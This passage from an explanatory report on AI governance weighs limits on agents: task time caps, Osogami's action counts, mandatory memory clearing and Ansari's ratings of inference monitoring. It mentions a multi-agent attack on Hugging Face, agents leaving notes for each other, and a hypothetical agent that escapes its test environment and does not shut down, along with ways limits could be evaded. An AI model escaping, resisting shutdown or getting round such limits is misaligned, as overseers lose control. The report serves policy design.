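Forged licences are another key risk, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Unmetered chips may be a bigger risk at first, because the security circuits in the off-switch design require new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the wait for this hardware a central unresolved problem, because new chips take years to design and manufacture and even longer to replace the old ones.

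### Tasks with a fixed end

The idea of giving AI only tasks with a defined end has a longer history. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own long-term goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a wide range of AI services, each doing a particular job. In a talk the year before, published as Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said such systems do what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

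Drexler expects competition to produce these limits without a law. A company that pays for computation wants a translation system to translate, and training it to translate efficiently removes whatever does not help. He writes that well-optimised parts of an AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is reason to expect less wasted computation, but if an agent's assigned job were to gain influence, the same optimisation would make it better at gaining influence.

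A law could turn Drexler's description into a rule by giving every task a maximum duration. An agent with 30 days at speed R could do at most e × R × 30 days of work, where e is useful work per FLOP. Total work across tasks would still grow if each task started from the last one's results. Drexler himself expects many loosely connected services to improve AI faster and faster without any long-running agent. In his later *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he finds that his model fits the development of language models quite well, although the technology surprised him.

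The effect of a time limit on AI tasks depends on how the rule defines a task. Nicholas Carlini's agents wrote their C compiler over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions. A one-day limit on each session would probably not have stopped them, but a one-week limit on the whole project would have.

Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent takes instead of the time. Developers would tell a regulator what the agent can do, how many actions it may take before a person steps in, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. Only actions that affect the outside world need to count, such as sending a request to another company's server. At the limit, the agent could consult a person and continue under close supervision.

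This limit does not depend on speed, so an agent slowed tenfold would have the same allowance and just take longer to use it. The proposal also applies the limit to groups by treating the linked actions of several agents as one graph. In the attack on Hugging Face, a limit of 1,000 actions for the whole group would have ended the attack after about 6% of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered. A separate limit of 1,000 for each of about 1,200 agents would have allowed 1.2 million actions.

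In its simplest form, Osogami's rule permits action sequences of a given length once there is good evidence that sequences one action shorter are very safe. If each extra action took a week to approve, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 would take 17 years. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of agents' autonomy, but regulators would probably approve larger steps, and evidence that 100 actions are safe is weaker support for allowing 200 than for allowing 101. He also suggests that agents count their own actions and shut down at the limit. An agent that had escaped its test environment might not shut down, so the counter should run outside the agent. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

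### Clearing what agents remember

Drexler notes that computers store memory separately from the programs that use it. An operator can therefore let an AI complete a task and then prevent it from carrying anything over to the next one. A law could require operators to do this at regular intervals.

Suppose operators have to clear an agent's memory every 30 days, and a share f of its accumulated progress survives each time. Its progress, measured in days of work at full speed, then approaches but never exceeds

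**maximum progress = 30 ÷ (1 − f)**

The second and third columns of the table compare an agent at full speed with one slowed tenfold.

| Share of progress that survives | Maximum at full speed | Maximum at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 days of work | 3 days of work |
| 50% | 60 days | 6 days |
| 90% | 300 days | 30 days |
| 99% | 3,000 days | 300 days |
| 100% | No maximum | No maximum |

Here a rate cap does lower the total, because the agent gets less done before each clearing. This holds only if the clearings happen at set times. If the law instead allowed a fixed number of operations between clearings, the slowed agent would reach the same maximum as the fast one.

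In practice, f may be close to 100%. Carlini's project kept advancing from one session to the next because the code, tests and notes stayed on disk. A law that required clearing only the model's memory would hardly have affected it. To lower f, operators would also have to delete the files, including the useful product.

A more practical version would let people keep everything but give the next agent only what a person had reviewed. Progress would then depend on how much people can read. Auditors would still have the long-term records they need to catch a slow, hidden project, but agents would have to be prevented from opening those records.

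Deletion is hard to verify because an inspector can confirm that one disk is empty but not that no copy exists elsewhere. A surviving copy could be as easy to overlook as the notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other. Some data already expires for commercial reasons. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps reusable results from a customer's earlier prompts for at most an hour on its older models. This expiry does not make an agent forget, because its operator can send the same text again.

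Compulsory expiry of the model itself would limit even less, because companies already pass a retired model's work to its successor.

### What regulators could enforce now

Ansari rated 20 ways to govern inference, mainly from the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. The table shows the ratings that matter most for limits on total work.

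| What a limit would need | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| A count of the tokens used in each request | In use at all four companies |
| A way to limit or suspend a customer's access | In use at all four, though suspension procedures are incomplete |
| A signed record of an agent's use of tools | In use at two companies |
| A certificate linking each output to its model and input | Roughly five to ten years away |

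A simple allowance for each customer is therefore possible today, but full causal accounting is not. Even the allowance would require converting tokens into FLOP, since a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Aguirre would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and only later require cryptographic proof for each output. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) also recommends monitoring inference compute.

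A method already in commercial use may still fail to withstand cheating. Ansari found none of the 20 methods adequate against a government that runs AI on its own computers, and rated 17 of them inadequate. A customer could also split work among many small deployments that each stay below the level regulators monitor. These are largely one researcher's judgements, although a second person checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

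Closer monitoring would also reveal more about users. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to surveillance of private communications, and considers it an open question whether privacy laws would allow enough monitoring to enforce such rules. A meter in the chip would reveal less, because it can count operations without recording what users asked.
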